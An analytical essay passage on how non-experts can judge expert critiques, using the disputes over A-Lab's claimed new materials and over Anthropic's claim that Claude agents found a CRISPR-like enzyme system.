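Critiques may convince non-experts when the flaw is visible. Anyone can look at the diffraction pattern for the magnesium nickel oxide and see that a peak is missing at 21 degrees. Non-experts can't see the flaw in the lead tin antimony oxide the same way, because the ordered and disordered crystals give almost the same pattern. If visibility decided what people believed, readers should have accepted the objection to the nickel compound and hesitated over the tin one.

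There is no sign that non-experts found some of the critiques more convincing than others. News reports gave only the critics' total, that none of A-Lab's 43 products was a new material, and this total included the tin compound. Few readers would have known that the evidence was stronger for some products than for others. Because the critics counted all the cases together, their weakest objections looked as strong as their best ones.

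A visible flaw can also mislead. A reader who saw the 18 very poor fits could easily conclude that the robots had not made those compounds. But the team's re-analysis must have upheld at least 11 of them, even if the other seven were the four it found inconclusive, the one it removed because of the training data and the two finished by hand. The team was judging its own work, probably by a lenient rule. Still, the critics had claimed only that the fits were too poor to identify the samples, and a reader could not tell from a poor fit whether the team's claim was false or just badly supported.

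When a flaw is visible, a reader can confirm what the critic says is present or missing without trusting anybody, but she still needs an expert to tell her what follows from it. Visible flaws are therefore useful to a careful reader, but nothing in the episode shows that they were what persuaded people.

### A record open to both sides

Leeman and colleagues argued from curves that their opponents had published, and Cheetham and Seshadri from a database that anyone could download. If Cheetham and Seshadri had invented TbSmF₃₀, a sceptical reader could have looked for the entry and found nothing. Most readers never looked, but critics are less likely to invent evidence when they know that somebody might check.

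The published scan of the magnesium vanadium copper oxide leaves out the peak that would reveal ordering, so readers would have to trust whoever had the powder for any claim about that peak.

Sharing evidence does not settle a dispute if the evidence is too limited. For the barium zirconium tin oxide, both sides worked from the same measurement, but the critics fitted it as a mixture, while the team's literature list points to a single solid solution. The team had the original data and the critics traced theirs from a graph, but that probably explains little of the disagreement about which crystals were in the crucible.

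An open record therefore mostly guards against fabrication and carelessness. It may have made the critics more trustworthy but not more persuasive, since a reader of a short news story would not have known that the curves were public.

### An opponent who has to answer

A judge can learn from a debater's failure to answer. By spring 2024 the critics had examined every compound, and the A-Lab team had not published a reply at the same level of detail. A novice applying Goldman's test would have concluded that the critics knew more.

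That inference was right about novelty, a claim the team later gave up. The team did have an answer on whether the software had identified its products correctly, but it did not appear until January 2026. Palgrave and Schoop do not appear to have published a reply since then, so the same test would now favour the team. Goldman had in mind a novice watching or reading a full debate in which both sides get to respond. When the two sides publish years apart, the lack of a reply may only mean that one side is still working on it.

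The A-Lab team, which eventually had to answer in a journal and satisfy independent reviewers, made concessions, while DeepMind answered through a statement to reporters and made none.

The critics had already convinced several chemists and reporters before the correction appeared, so a critique can convince people without getting a full answer. The lack of one may even have helped. An obligation to answer makes it more likely that the people who are convinced end up being right, but only for those still paying attention two years later.

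### Disputes about a word

One might expect critiques to convince non-experts on matters of fact but not on what a word means. Cheetham and Seshadri's objection to the word "materials" fits this expectation, because a reader could accept either side's meaning without learning anything about the crystals.

The dispute over "novel" was also about a word, with at least five senses of "new" in circulation, but it was where the two sides came closest to agreement. They never settled the factual question of what some of the crucibles contained. Once "novel" meant that nobody had reported the compound before, a literature search could test the claim, and the team did one and published the results. No comparable test was available for the contents of some of the powders, such as the lead tin antimony oxide.

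It is therefore more useful to ask whether both sides would accept the result of the same check than whether they disagree about a fact or the meaning of a word. There was such a check for "novel" once someone had defined it, but there was never one for "material". There was also none for the structure of the tin compound while a powder pattern was the only evidence.

### A critic who is wrong

Suppose A-Lab really had made 36 new compounds, all ordered as predicted, but a crystallographer as well qualified as Palgrave mistakenly believed otherwise. The crystallographer publishes a paper in the same form as the one by Leeman and colleagues, with traced curves, alternative fits, four types of alleged error, and a table listing alleged faults in 35 of the 36 compounds.

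A critic could mislead non-experts without lying. At least six of A-Lab's compounds would give nearly the same diffraction pattern whether ordered or disordered, so he could fit each of those with a known disordered relative and say that the simpler explanation is better. He could call moderate mismatches very poor fits, since no single statistic marks the boundary. He could also use a loose rule for what counts as an earlier report, which the searches for known relatives of GNoME's crystals showed can greatly raise the count.

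A short news story about his paper would be hard to tell from 404 Media's account of the real critique. It would report the same conclusion, the same total and similar university affiliations, and its readers would have as much reason to believe it.

Some checks would catch a dishonest critic. If the magnesium nickel oxide were ordered, the published pattern would have a peak at 21 degrees, and the critic could not claim it was missing. He would probably object to that compound on other grounds or move on to a harder one, which is another reason for a judge to pick compounds at random instead of relying on the critic's examples. Another chemist could look up the papers he cites and see whether they describe the same compound, and the Berkeley team could measure the powder again in the diffractometer.

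The most direct test would be to measure how often he objects to good work. Someone could mix A-Lab's patterns with patterns from compounds that everyone agrees were new and correctly identified, and ask him to review them all blind. Suppose he finds a serious error in 95 per cent of the bad analyses and 60 per cent of the good ones. An objection from him would then multiply the odds that an analysis is bad by only about 1.6 (0.95/0.6), which is weak evidence. He would also object to about 22 of 36 sound analyses. Jakob's neural network has a measured rate of this kind, just under 5 per cent on its test set, but nobody has measured one for any human critic in this dispute, including those who turned out to be largely right about novelty.

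Peer review might not have stopped him. The real critique passed review despite a misread success rate and a table that disagrees with its text, which suggests that the referees did not check every number. The strongest confirmation of the critics' argument about novelty came about two years later, from the A-Lab team's literature search.

### Anthropic's enzyme and Mestre's objection

A September 2026 dispute in biology lacked several of the features that made the A-Lab critique checkable. Anthropic had its AI model Claude search DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to NDTV Profit's *Claude Uncovers CRISPR Like Previously Unknown Enzyme System Hidden in Bacteriophages*, about 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours, identified more than 200,000 of these enzymes, and narrowed 3,500 candidate systems to 20. One agent found a repeating stretch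 of DNA beside the gene for an odd reverse transcriptase in viruses that infect bacteria.

The pattern reminded Anthropic's scientists of CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for gene editing, though they do not yet know what the new system does. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had found the enzyme and claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and an accompanying protein. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with the discovery, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

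Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. He had also shared drafts about them with Claude, which he used in his work. According to *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, an Irish Times reprint of a New York Times report, Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them.

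Hardly anyone could check Mestre's objection. elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* reports that his results were in no journal and on no preprint server, so readers could not compare his drafts with Anthropic's sequences the way readers of the A-Lab critique could compare a traced curve with the original. The dates are also unclear. elDiarioAR reports that his team characterised both the enzymes and their RNA in 2022, while the New York Times dates the enzymes to 2022 and the RNA to more than a year before the announcement. The difference matters because the repeats that encode the RNA are part of what Anthropic claimed as new. A company that Mestre had advised filed a patent application in 2023 that included his enzymes, but if the later date is right, the application is unlikely to describe the repeats.

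The press still took the objection seriously within days, so an objection can gain credibility even when readers cannot see a flaw or inspect a record. This may be partly because disputing a claim of priority is easier than establishing one. Readers could doubt that Claude was first without believing Mestre.

They also had testimony from Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, who told the newspaper that he and others had discussed these systems with Mestre for years. Shipman was describing his own conversations, so his agreement passes Goldman's test of independence on whether Mestre knew of the systems earlier. It is weaker evidence that the two sets of sequences match, which would have to be checked by comparing them. The reporters reviewed Mestre's messages and figures, which seemed to show that he had used Claude extensively. That supports his account of how he worked,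 but not the suspicion that his work reached the model.

Feng Zhang of MIT, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, reviewed the preprint and called the repeats "genuinely intriguing". His reputation should impress a novice, but the quotation came from Anthropic's news release, and a company is unlikely to print unfavourable quotations. Zhang's remark is also compatible with everything Mestre said.

Much of the rest of the dispute was over what counted as "new" and as a "discovery". Anthropic said it knew of no published work, and Mestre said that his was unpublished, so the system could be new to the literature but already familiar to several laboratories. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a biologist's viral post arguing that finding a strange cluster of genes is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working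 out what it does. By that standard, no one had made a discovery yet, regardless of who saw the repeats first.

The claim of autonomy is easier to test. Mestre told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that he could not demonstrate that Anthropic had taken his work. He thought it more plausible that the search had involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas, pointed out that four of the preprint's six authors were senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought it was a real shift that the system, given only a broad direction, had used its own judgement about what was interesting.

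The company's scientists gave the agents five example enzymes, but their report did not include the exact prompts. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues cite session transcripts in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* as evidence that Claude found the family by examining the DNA and recognising the repeats. Outside biologists with the full transcripts and prompts could judge how much help the agents had. A biologist whom both sides trusted could also compare Mestre's dated drafts with the published sequences to see whether he had found the same thing, and when.

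Neither check would settle whether Claude had learned about the repeats from Mestre. An agent that had learned the idea in training might examine the DNA and report the pattern in much the same way as one that had not, and only Anthropic can search the training data.
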